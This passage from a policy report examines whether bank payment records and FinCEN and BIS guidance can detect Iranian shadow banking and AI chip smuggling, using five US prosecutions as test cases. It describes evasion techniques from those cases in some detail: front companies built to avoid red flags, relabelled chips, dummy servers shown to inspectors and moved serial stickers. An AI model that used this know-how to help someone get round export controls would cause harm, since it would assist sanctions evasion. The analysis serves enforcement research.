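The strongest recent evidence that bank reports can expose a large network is an analysis of suspected Iranian "shadow banking", published on 23 November 2026 by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In this system, exchange houses in Iran run front companies in places such as Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The front companies receive money from oil sales and other trade abroad, and some use it to buy weapons components, so the same accounts can handle both the income and the purchases.

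FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of activity potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). The largest flow, about $2.6 billion, went from banks in mainland China to banks in the Emirates. The next largest, also to the Emirates, came from Singapore ($981 million) and the United Kingdom ($922 million). The industries involved included oil, shipping, investment and technology procurement.

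The $14.7 billion is far more than any single case in the FATF's report, but the activity is only "potentially" Iranian, and the published summary does not show how much of it paid for technology. FinCEN had also sent banks several lists of Iranian red flags since June 2025. Banks that follow such a list will report what is on it, so the analysis may partly reflect FinCEN's own earlier advice. Reporting a payment to FinCEN also does not stop it, so much of the money had probably reached its destination before anyone at the Treasury saw the reports.

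On the same day, US Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* announced sanctions on more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key people. The Treasury had already sanctioned nearly 50 people and companies in Iranian shadow banking in June 2024. Between the two rounds, according to FinCEN, the networks' methods stayed much the same. This suggests that the 2024 sanctions did not hurt the networks badly, or that they could replace the lost companies cheaply enough not to need new methods.

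Other American measures in 2026 targeted banks. FinCEN proposed to cut off Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati arm of an Egyptian bank, from accounts at American banks. The bank is suspected of processing billions for Iran in two and a half years, according to US Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*. In October the Treasury warned foreign banks that they could face sanctions without notice if they did business with Iran, according to Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026). On 15 October FinCEN asked banks to look out for Iranian abuse of religious charities, including the diversion of tithes, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Iraqi Bank and Iranian Offshore Lenders* (2026).

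A foreign bank that loses its American accounts can no longer easily make dollar payments for any customer, so it has much more to fear from that loss than from a bad FATF rating. The threat gives banks a reason to drop business they can recognise as Iranian, but it does little to help a careful bank recognise an Iranian front company that trades in electronic components from an office in Hong Kong.

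### Do the rules stop purchases that nobody hears about?

Defenders of the system can reasonably argue that its main benefit is deterrence, which case counts don't capture. If a supplier turns down an order or a broker decides the risk is too high, investigators have no case to write up. The argument is hard to disprove, because there would be few cases whether the system deterred nearly everyone or detected almost nothing. There seems to be no published estimate of how many purchases the financial rules have prevented.

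A few cases give some idea of the effect banks can have. Toll, an Australian freight company, used American banks to make or receive nearly 3,000 payments that benefited sanctioned parties or involved sanctioned countries. In June 2016, after a bank questioned its compliance, Toll stopped all business with countries under US sanctions. A single bank had changed a large company's behaviour across several countries, although Toll did not put proper checks in place and later had to settle with the Treasury. Large penalties presumably reinforce the effect, such as the more than $508 million that British American Tobacco agreed in 2023 to pay over its sales to North Korea.

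These are big companies with a lot of lawful business to lose. A small intermediary may react differently. In 2022 a Portuguese company tried to export motors that can be used in drones, supposedly to Kazakhstan, but dropped the deal after questions about the destination. The next year it exported other security and defence goods through Serbia and Hong Kong, probably to Russia. The questions seem to have blocked one route and led the company to find two others, though in 2022 they would have appeared to deter it.

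It is easier to show that evasion has become more difficult. The number of countries hosting North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four, partly because host governments enforced the sanctions. North Korean ships often pay cash for fuel they take on at sea, and the country's agents have to borrow other people's bank cards. These methods must be slower and riskier than ordinary transfers. However, the FATF said in 2024 that North Korea's connections with the international financial system had recently increased.

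The extra cost may also be small compared with the sums involved. In the Foreign Trade Bank case, at least $2.5 billion passed through just over 250 front companies, or about $10 million each. If registering a company and finding a nominal owner costs $50,000, which is only a guess, that is half a per cent of the money the company moves. Brokers' commissions would add to this, but the total would have to be many times higher to deter a government that wants nuclear weapons and can steal $1.5 billion in a single theft. Delay may matter more than money, since an engineer waiting for a particular part cannot always buy a substitute. The FATF's cases contain no measurements of how long networks had to wait.

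The best-supported claim is that payment records help once investigators have a suspect. In the United Arab Emirates, confidential sources pointed investigators to five companies that were dealing with an exchange house under US sanctions. The central bank then found 42 linked accounts, and the authorities froze about $18 million in them. Inspection reports showed that the companies shared an address and tended to change their trading names before inspectors came. Spanish police analysed the finances of companies that were sending military parts and chemicals to Russia, and found an unusual volume of sales and transfers from unexpected places. In Canada, police used payment records to identify people they had not known about.

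Some of this would be possible without any rules on proliferation financing. Banks keep payment records for their own purposes and under money-laundering laws, and police can usually get a court order for the accounts of a known suspect. A suspicious activity report adds most when it covers an account the police would not have thought to request, as happened in Canada. Such a report can help even if the bank is unsure what the crime is.

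## What must banks already do about export-controlled goods?

The United States goes further than the FATF's duty to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. American banks must report payments they suspect of helping someone evade export controls, and a bank anywhere can break US law by knowingly financing an illegal export of controlled goods. Both rules already cover AI chips, though a bank seldom knows which goods a payment is for.

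### Three notices and two keywords

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN and BIS began alerting banks to signs of export-control evasion. Their first joint alert, on 28 June 2022, listed 22 red flags. A second, on 19 May 2023, added nine more and a list of "high priority" goods by Harmonized System code, which customs officers use to classify products. Deals involving those goods call for closer checks, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023). Banks' duty to report suspicious activity did not change, but the authorities now expected them to look for more signs of it, as the lawyer Terence Grugan told S&P Global after the first alert.

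The third notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), dated 6 November, extended this approach beyond Russia with 13 red flags for evasion anywhere in the world. They include a customer who pays far more than the market price, goods that don't fit the buyer's line of business, and a buyer who shares an address or an owner with a company on a US restricted list. FinCEN and BIS also tell banks to review descriptions of goods where they have them. They single out AI chips and graphics processing units, the type of processor that does most AI work, among other technologies. American banks have had official advice for three years to watch for AI chips.

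The notices also gave banks two keywords to put in their suspicious activity reports, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS for Russia and FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for everywhere else. The keywords help investigators find the relevant reports among the millions that American firms file each year. BIS needs this help because it has few agents. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran its export enforcement, said that he had about 150 for the whole country, fewer than one arm of the Department of Homeland Security had in Tampa alone, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. FinCEN said that cases involving advanced semiconductors would be among those to get priority.

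Using a keyword is voluntary, but American rules require a bank to report a transaction if it has reason to suspect that someone is using the bank to facilitate crime, including export-control evasion. This requirement fills the gap that Recommendation 20 leaves in the FATF's reporting rules.

### The ban on financing an illegal export

To stop payments rather than just have them reported, the United States relies mainly on General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. The rule bars anyone from financing or otherwise servicing goods covered by the regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. It covers banks of any nationality in any country, so it can apply to a bank in Singapore or Hong Kong that has no American customers. The goods covered are all those in the United States, American goods anywhere, and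 some foreign goods made with American parts or technology.

General Prohibition 10 works like the activity-based UN bans that the FATF leaves out of its reviews. A bank must refuse to finance a deal it knows is illegal, even if no one involved is on any list. If an AI company confessed to secretly buying chips through a trading firm, a bank that saw the confession could not lawfully finance the chips, although the FATF's standards would not require it to freeze any assets.

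Civil fines can reach about $365,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Blank Rome's March 2024 overview, *Export Controls Are a New National Security Focus*. For a $100 million chip order, that would be $200 million. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. However, lawyers who spoke to the trade magazine Global Trade Review in 2023 thought the authorities were unlikely to punish a bank for handling such payments unless its controls had systemic defects, according to the magazine's *Banks report US$1bn of suspected Russian export control evasion*.

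### What counts as knowledge?

A bank's obligations depend heavily on what it "knows". *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) explains how BIS applies the term to banks. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness if a bank consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

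One red flag is usually not enough to show knowledge, but BIS says that each of these four can be:

- a customer refuses to give details about the end user, the use of the goods or who owns the company
- a party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list
- a party shares an address with a company on the Entity List or the Treasury's main sanctions list, or uses an address that BIS has identified as high-risk
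- a payment that was due to come from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

Suppose that in January a bank in Singapore handles a $3 million payment from a small trading company to a reseller of servers that fall under US export law. In February, an analyst notices that the company shares an address with a firm on the Entity List and asks the company who will use the servers, but it refuses to answer. The January payment probably did not break General Prohibition 10, because the bank did not know about the problem then. The bank risks breaking the rule if it processes another payment for the company in March without resolving these red flags.

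The bank could resolve them by confirming that the goods need no licence or that the exporter has one. BIS will not confirm to a bank that someone else's licence exists, so the bank has to ask its customer for a copy. The bank may generally rely on its customer's statements about compliance unless it has reason to think they are false.

A well-prepared front company can avoid all four red flags. It can use a new name and an address with no suspicious history, and answer the bank's questions with a plausible lie instead of refusing. The red flags work better against careless buyers and those that reuse the offices of companies the authorities have already exposed.

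### Do banks have to check before they pay?

Banks usually don't have to check payments for export violations before processing them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts that they lack the information to assess every one. BIS instead recommends that banks review transactions afterwards and act on what they find before serving the same parties again. It also recommends checking new customers against its restricted lists, and asking listed customers that trade in controlled goods to certify that they have adequate export controls.

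BIS makes an exception for cross-border payments that are likely to involve exports from the United States or re-exports of American goods. It recommends that banks screen these in real time against the names and addresses of the highest-risk parties, which include people barred from exporting, foreign military-intelligence bodies, and certain companies on the Entity List. Some of these listed entities are Chinese supercomputing centres, so a direct payment from one of them to an American server company should trigger an alert before the money moves. If there is a match, BIS recommends that the bank stop the payment until it has established that the export is lawful.

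Even then, the bank only has to screen the parties it knows about from its ordinary business, such as the payer and the payee. BIS does not expect it to ask for more names, so a hidden buyer behind a trading company would pass the screening. This limit is reasonable, since a bank could not question every customer about every invoice, but it makes it safer for a bank to know less about a sale. BIS warns against deliberate ignorance, yet a bank that never collected shipping data can fairly say that it wasn't deliberately avoiding information.

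After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may also send it information showing that a violation has occurred or is planned. Once it has this knowledge, the bank must avoid financing further illegal exports, if necessary by closing the customer's account. This is a form of feedback, which firms told the FATF they rarely get.

All this is guidance on an existing rule. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that BIS adopted no new regulations but implied a significant expansion of banks' obligations. Export Compliance Daily's *Banks Need Better Data to Catch Export Control Evasion, Industry Official Says* (2024) quotes Frank Calestino of Bank of America, who complained in April 2024, six months before the guidance, that banks had no mandate to do what was necessary to find evaders. He asked for a discussion of what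 banks were required to do "rather than asked to do". David Wolff, a trade lawyer quoted in the same article, said that banks had far fewer staff and less expertise for export controls than for sanctions.

The same article gives an example from Kharon, a company that sells risk data, of what better data could do. Sinno Group, a Hong Kong company, was on no US list, so ordinary name screening would miss it. According to Kharon, Sinno Group's owner also owned Sinno Electronics, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 2022, and Sinno Group shared an address with another unlisted company that had shipped controlled goods to Russia. Calestino replied that the hard part for many banks is obtaining such information and acting on it before the payment goes through.

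### Almost $1 billion in suspicious payments

The best evidence on what banks' reports achieve is FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* (September 2023). It covers 333 reports containing the Russia keyword that firms filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 96 per cent of them. The 333 reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, or about $3 million per report.

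The total overstates how much money bought forbidden goods. It includes attempted transactions, payments that never went through, and reports that update or correct earlier ones. Some transactions date back to April 2016. A bank's suspicion also does not show that a sale was illegal. But the total leaves out transactions the banks failed to notice.

In one case, an American maker of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022, then from a company in Central Asia from October 2022 to January 2023. The seller's bank could see that a new customer had appeared just as the Russian ones stopped paying, even without identifying the parts. In most of the reports, the payment details did not specify the item, but the bank could work out the company's industry from public sources or its own customer records.

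According to FinCEN, BIS passed these leads to its agents to help open new investigations and support existing ones. BIS also used them to choose companies for the Entity List. FinCEN also says the reports contributed to seizures of unauthorised exports. In May 2023, Axelrod said that one in three of the reports with the Russia keyword had been "directly useful and actioned", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023).

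Axelrod's office had asked for the reports and wanted banks to file more. Neither he nor FinCEN said how many cases ended in a conviction or how many goods investigators stopped. Still, one useful report in three is very good for work with so many false alarms. The new investigations also suggest that banks are sometimes the first to notice a procurement network, which hardly ever happened in the cases that governments gave the FATF. Banks may do better when the authorities tell them what to look for and make the resulting reports easy to find.

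### Why Russia is easier to spot than a chip

The Russian results may not carry over to chips. US officials told the FATF that banks had submitted more reports with the Russia keyword than with the global one. They attributed this mainly to the broader restrictions on Russia and Belarus, which make it easier for banks to recognise related payments in the information they receive.

A bank can often see a connection to Russia in an address, a customer's trading history or the payer's parent company. Because the United States restricts so many exports to Russia, that connection is a good reason to ask questions. A connection to China is much weaker evidence of an illegal sale, because most American trade with China is legal. To recognise an illegal chip sale, the bank may need to know the model of the chip, where it is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and whether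 the exporter has a licence. An ordinary payment message does not reliably contain any of this information.

The priority customs codes would also help less with chips. A customs code describes a type of product, not its performance, so an AI server can have the same code as many ordinary computers. Even with the invoice, a bank would need to look up the model and compare its performance with limits that BIS changes from time to time.

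BIS also recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. This lets banks apply a rule about goods by checking names. The lists come from public trade data, and one is free. BIS's guidance to banks offers no such list for companies that have sent AI chips to China. Such a list would be harder to compile from trade data if smugglers declared the chips as something else.

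Foreign banks also face more legal risk over Russia than over chip sales. A US executive order of December 2023 allows the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from American correspondent accounts, or freeze their assets, if they handle transactions for Russia's military industry. General Prohibition 10 also applies to chip sales, but to enforce it against a bank, the authorities would have to show that the bank knew about a violation.

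The licensing rule of November 2026 could make chip payments somewhat easier to assess, because it covers five whole countries. If a Malaysian company with no American parent pays for advanced servers, the bank can ask for a copy of the licence without working out whether the chips will go on to China. This works only if the bank knows that the payment is for advanced chips.

### Eleven warning signs for AI chips

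On 13 May 2025, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 red flags specific to AI chips. The guidance is for exporters and other companies in the chip trade and does not mention any duties of banks. The table gives the red flags, with two combined in the first row, and what the buyer's bank could probably check.

| Red flag | Could the buyer's bank check it? |
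|---|---|
| The buyer first received advanced chips after October 2022, or received far more after that date | Partly, if it recognises payments to chip sellers |
| The buyer gives a home address and no other location for a large number of chips | The address, but not the number of chips |
| The buyer or recipient has little online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Yes |
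| The delivery address is unknown, or it is unclear where the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is | The ownership, but not the delivery address |
| The recipient on the shipping papers is a business with no need for many chips, such as a freight company | Only with trade documents |
| The buyer's address matches or resembles that of a listed party | Yes |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Only if it knows the end user |
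| The buyer is in a country to which chip exports need a licence | The country, but not whether there is a licence |
| The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips | Not normally |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China | Not normally |

The two red flags that depend on October 2022, when the controls began, are the most doubtful. They could catch a company that started buying chips to pass on to customers in China who could no longer buy them. But they also fit much of the industry, because ChatGPT came out the next month and honest companies all over the world then started buying AI chips or bought many more. The similar pattern in the Russian data was more informative because a new buyer replaced an old one at the same supplier.

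Signs that involve the data centre are better evidence, because a front company cannot easily fake a building with enough electricity. BIS recommends that sellers get written confirmation that a data centre can run the servers, and either visit it or use an independent auditor. It advises closer scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers. A server with eight H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power roughly 8,000 chips, not counting cooling. A bank that only transfers the payment for the servers would not know the data centre's power supply, though a bank that lends money for its construction might.

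BIS issued separate guidance on Chinese-made AI chips at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, BIS told industry that the design and production of some Chinese chips, such as certain Huawei Ascend models, had probably violated US export rules. A bank that knowingly finances a purchase of those chips will now find it hard to argue that it was unaware of the problem. To give banks similar notice about smuggled Nvidia chips, BIS would have to name the companies or shipments involved, not just the model, because most sales of the same model are legal.

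### What changed in 2026

While BIS was tightening the chip rules, the Treasury was reducing what companies must disclose about their owners. On 14 August 2026, a final rule permanently exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). An interim rule had already suspended the requirement in March 2025. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who are not American.

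The rule left in place banks' separate duty to ask company customers who owns them. But an investigator who suspects a front company in Florida can no longer look up its owner in FinCEN's ownership records, and must rely on what the company told its bank or on other evidence. A dishonest company could have lied to FinCEN too, but a false filing would have given investigators another statement to compare with the bank's records, and prosecutors another offence to charge.

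FinCEN also withdrew a plan to make banks collect and pass on more information about cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The October 2020 proposal would have lowered the threshold for these records from $3,000 to $250 and applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. Its withdrawal matters much less for chips than the end of ownership reporting, because a single advanced server costs far more than $3,000 and the existing rule already covers an ordinary bank transfer for one.

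Under proposals from April and July 2026, FinCEN and the main banking regulators would have banks build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and spend more effort on higher-risk customers. This could help detect chip smuggling if a bank moved analysts from routine alerts to trading companies that buy controlled electronics. But FinCEN's priorities, set in June 2021, include proliferation financing and do not name chip smuggling, and many of the alerts FinCEN issued in the third quarter of 2026 were about fraud. One covered suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. FinCEN had found 33,904 reports on these scams in 28 months, about a hundred times as many as in its study of Russian export controls.

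The Federal Reserve's version, which resembles the others, would also have supervisors concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated ones. A bank that missed a single front company would then be less likely to face action from its supervisor, though it could still break General Prohibition 10 if it knew about the violation.

On 2 September 2026 the regulators confirmed that a bank may ask a customer about a suspicious transaction, including its purpose and the source of the money, as long as the bank does not disclose that a suspicious activity report exists. Some banks may have worried that such questions would themselves reveal a confidential report. A bank that finds a chip purchase suspicious can, for example, ask for the contract, the end user's name and the export licence.

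## Would payment records have exposed the known AI chip smuggling cases?

The published warning signs can be tested against real purchases in five American prosecutions. In three, the chip buyer's bank could probably have seen something odd. But the largest case, over servers made by the American company Super Micro, accounts for more than four-fifths of the money, and most of its payments would have looked like ordinary trade.

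Most details of these cases come from charging documents, so they are allegations unless a defendant has pleaded guilty. EconoTimes reports that the US cases have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also one ruling that excluded key evidence.

| Case | Value of the goods | Known payments | Basis for the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Transfers from Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million | Criminal complaint |
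| Janford Realtor | 400 chips exported, more attempted | Over $3.89 million from China | Indictment |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | Over $50 million from China to one company | Guilty pleas by that company and its owner, charges against two other men |
| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million | Unclear | Indictment |
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | About $2.5 billion | A foreign buyer's payments for servers | One guilty plea, charges against three other people |

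### ALX Solutions: the wrong companies paid

ALX Solutions, in El Monte, California, was founded 20 days after the United States began requiring licences for the chips in the case, according to Morrison Foerster. Prosecutors say the two people behind it exported chips to China without a licence from October 2022 to July 2025.

The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments from ALX to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods paid ALX. Firms in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including a Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024.

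To ALX's bank, this would have looked much like a small exporter's business, with Asian customers sending money and the company paying an American supplier. The bank could not tell from the payments that the goods were going to somebody else. It would have needed the export declarations, which banks generally cannot see.

The bank knew how old the company was. But Americans file more than 400,000 applications to start a business in a typical month, so a company that opens soon after a rule change is suspicious only if the bank knows it sells AI chips.

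Payment records might have revealed more about one order. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that in 2023 ALX allegedly told Super Micro that goods on an invoice for more than $28.4 million were for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not verify that the chips had arrived. The order was very large for a company about a year old, so if ALX paid the invoice, its bank had a good reason to ask for the paperwork and look up the customer.

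Matching customs records with payments would have helped more in this case than in the other four. A single payment from a third party can have an innocent explanation, such as a parent company paying a subsidiary's bill, but 21 shipments without a payment from any of the recipients are much harder to explain.

### Janford Realtor: a property firm that bought chips

Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never completed a property deal, according to prosecutors. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* reports over $3.89 million in transfers from China. The defendants allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and the other of 50 separate H200 chips.

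Foreigners often buy homes in Florida, so money from China arriving at a property firm there is not strange in itself. The firm's outgoing payments should have raised more suspicion, because FinCEN and BIS list goods that don't fit the buyer's business as a red flag, and an estate agency paying for AI chips is a clear example. A prosecutor called the mismatch "a round peg in a square hole", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

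The bank would still have had to recognise the payee as a seller of computer equipment. If the money went to an unfamiliar middleman, the payment might have looked like a consultant's fee or a deposit on a building.

One of the defendants seems to have noticed the problem with the company's name. FOX 13 News reports that he tried to change it to "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025. A bank that already knew the company could have asked why an estate agency wanted such a name. But the warning sign existed only because the defendants used a property firm, when they could have spent a few hundred dollars to register a company that sounded like a computer dealer.

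### Hao Global: $50 million through a dormant company

The case with the most suspicious bank records is part of Operation Gatekeeper, the Justice Department's investigation of a wider network. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in 2014 and left it dormant for ten years. In October 2024 the company began buying chips. It agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

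On 10 October 2025, Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. More than $50 million in transfers to them originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. KEDT (2025) reported that the US Attorney called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reported that the company operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address and paid its supplier $53 million.

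A company with no business for ten years suddenly received more than $50 million and passed on about the same amount within eight months. If most of the money went through one bank, ordinary monitoring for money laundering ought to raise an alert without the bank knowing anything about chips. An analyst who looked up the address could have learned more.

The bank might have misunderstood what it saw, though. Much of the money came through companies in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, so the last payer on the transfer was often not Chinese. In his affidavit against another defendant, BIS agent Tyler Fox describes a Houston company whose dates and purchases match Hao Global's (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). He says it received at least $1.5 million directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong and other Chinese money indirectly, partly through front companies. If a bank had reported these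 transfers as possible money laundering, the report would have been useful to investigators, but it might not have included the keyword for export controls, and BIS might then have missed it.

The seller's bank had far less reason to be suspicious, since it would have seen one American company paying another. The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo, whose business in servers and other data-centre equipment took in $17.7 billion in 2025. Hao Global's $53 million was about 0.3 per cent of that. Lenovo called the deal "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

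### When the papers and the payments are both false

Some payment records would have helped little in the rest of the Gatekeeper investigation. Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiring with employees of the Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse cover Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. Export papers described similar goods as "adapters" and left the export-control classification blank.

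Some of these papers named a Colorado company as the seller. When agents went to its address, they found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. They also could not identify a valid bank account for it. Monitoring customers' accounts cannot expose a company that has no account. However, a customs official with access to payment data could have noticed that the company was supposedly selling goods abroad without being paid for them.

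After agents seized the chips, one of the alleged conspirators believed that the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return. According to Fox, he arranged for an American company to send the money and asked the agent to write that company a fictitious invoice. The money arrived in a government-controlled account in Houston. The sender's bank would have seen a domestic payment and, if it asked, could have been shown an invoice.

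### Earthmade Computer: servers for a server business

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The officials quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) described false paperwork and shipments through third countries but did not mention how the buyers paid. One FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

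*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the location of chips by radio, identifies the company as Earthmade Computer, a server business, and says the route went through Malaysia and Singapore. A server business would be expected to buy servers, so the sign that could have exposed Janford would have been missing here. If Chinese customers paid Earthmade directly, its bank might have asked for licences. If the money came from companies in Malaysia, the bank would have seen an American exporter with customers in a country to which exports of such chips did not yet require a licence. Whether payment records would have exposed the scheme therefore depends heavily on who paid Earthmade, which the public statements about paperwork do not establish.

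### Super Micro: large invoices between plausible companies

Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwanese branch, helped divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large. A Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Super Micro and Nvidia are not defendants.

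The alleged total of about $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the intermediary company bought. In the first indictment, prosecutors explicitly describe only $510 million worth going to China, in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Prosecutors also say that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China.

A new indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 charges a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, along with Liaw and Chang. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the conspirators diverted technology partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Shao allegedly helped finance and coordinate the shipments, according to International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed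 is not one of the three defendants.

Super Micro's own banks had almost nothing suspicious to notice. The company is a well-known manufacturer with annual sales of around $22 billion, and big customers pay it hundreds of millions of dollars. In this case, a foreign company ordered real servers and paid for them. Unlike in the ALX case, the company that paid seems to have been the buyer named in the sales papers. Even a letter of credit might not have helped, because a truthful bill of lading would have shown the servers going to Southeast Asia. They allegedly went on to China later, some in unmarked boxes.

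The buyer's bank knew more, since it could see where the buyer's money came from. But if the buyer was a cloud company, payments from China were easy to explain, because Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad legally and might well pay in advance. The bank would have needed to know whether the customer was paying to use the servers or to buy them.

Missing payments could have been one sign of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. If they use as much power as H200s, they would need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly $88 million a year, and a company hosting the servers would charge even more. A buyer that never paid to run this many servers would look suspicious. However, it might pay those bills from another bank, and a real data centre can wait months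 for power, so the lack of payments would be a late sign.

Ownership was another possible clue. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. It would have needed a licence if it had a Chinese parent, so banks' ordinary ownership checks could have mattered. But even specialists who studied the corporate records wrote only that the owners "may have ties", and a bank would have had trouble refusing a huge customer on that basis.

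If a bank had asked for proof that the buyer still had the servers, the buyer could probably also have deceived it with a convincing photograph, since prosecutors say the people involved fooled inspectors on site. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer, but the indictment says that inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

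### The red flags, case by case

The next table covers the chip buyer's bank, except where it names another bank. It uses the warning signs from FinCEN, BIS and the FATF, and the usual signs of money laundering.

| Case | What the bank could see | What needed shipping or sales papers | What looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | A new company with large payments from abroad | Freight companies as recipients, none of which paid | Asian customers paying an American exporter |
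| Janford Realtor | A property firm with no property deals, and perhaps payments for computers | Fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand | Foreign money reaching a Florida property firm |
| Hao Global | A dormant company that suddenly received and spent over $50 million, and a fake address | Falsely described goods | A domestic sale, as seen by Lenovo's bank |
| Earthmade Computer | Unclear | False information about the end user | A server business buying servers |
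| Super Micro and Megaspeed | Possibly unclear ownership and money from China | Little, until the servers left for China | Almost everything that Super Micro's banks saw |

Hao Global fails the test badly, Janford probably fails it, and ALX is a borderline case. Together the three account for well under a tenth of the value in the five cases, even if every chip Hao Global ordered counts as smuggled. Hao Global paid for only about a third of its order by value.

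The signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. An analyst at Hao Global's bank in early 2025 would have had to distinguish the company from other customers with sudden large transfers, such as a firm that had just sold a building or received an investment. The bank also could not have used the 11 warning signs for AI chips, which BIS published in May 2025, on the same day its agents removed the relabelled chips from the New Jersey warehouse. But the more general notice of November 2023 was available for most of the payments in these cases.

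The sample of known cases is also biased towards smuggling that banks could detect, because investigators are more likely to catch careless smugglers, who may leave odd payments as well as odd paperwork. Someone who bought a respectable computer dealer with ten years of accounts, and then placed modest orders, would be harder for both investigators and banks to find. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* quotes an exchange from another case, in which prosecutors say Stanley Yi Zheng told an associate to remove all references to China from a draft message because they would attract the US government's attention. Someone that careful about a message would probably also be careful about the reference on a bank transfer.

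### Who raised the alarm?

None of the public accounts above credits a bank's report with starting an investigation. They say surprisingly little about what did.

In the ALX case, the earliest known problem was the failed check in Singapore on the supposed customer. In December 2024, US customs officers examined a shipment containing chips that required a licence. Agents searched the company's office in the summer of 2025 and found messages on the defendants' phones about shipping chips to China through Malaysia. The payments appear in the complaint as evidence, but that does not show when investigators first obtained the payment records.

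The breakthrough in the New Jersey part of Gatekeeper came on 10 May 2025, when a logistics company's representative told agents about pallets in the warehouse and gave them photographs of Nvidia products. Agents were already investigating, and Fox does not explain what first made them suspicious. When he describes how they reached the warehouse, he mentions shipping records, interviews and customs filings, but no report from a bank.

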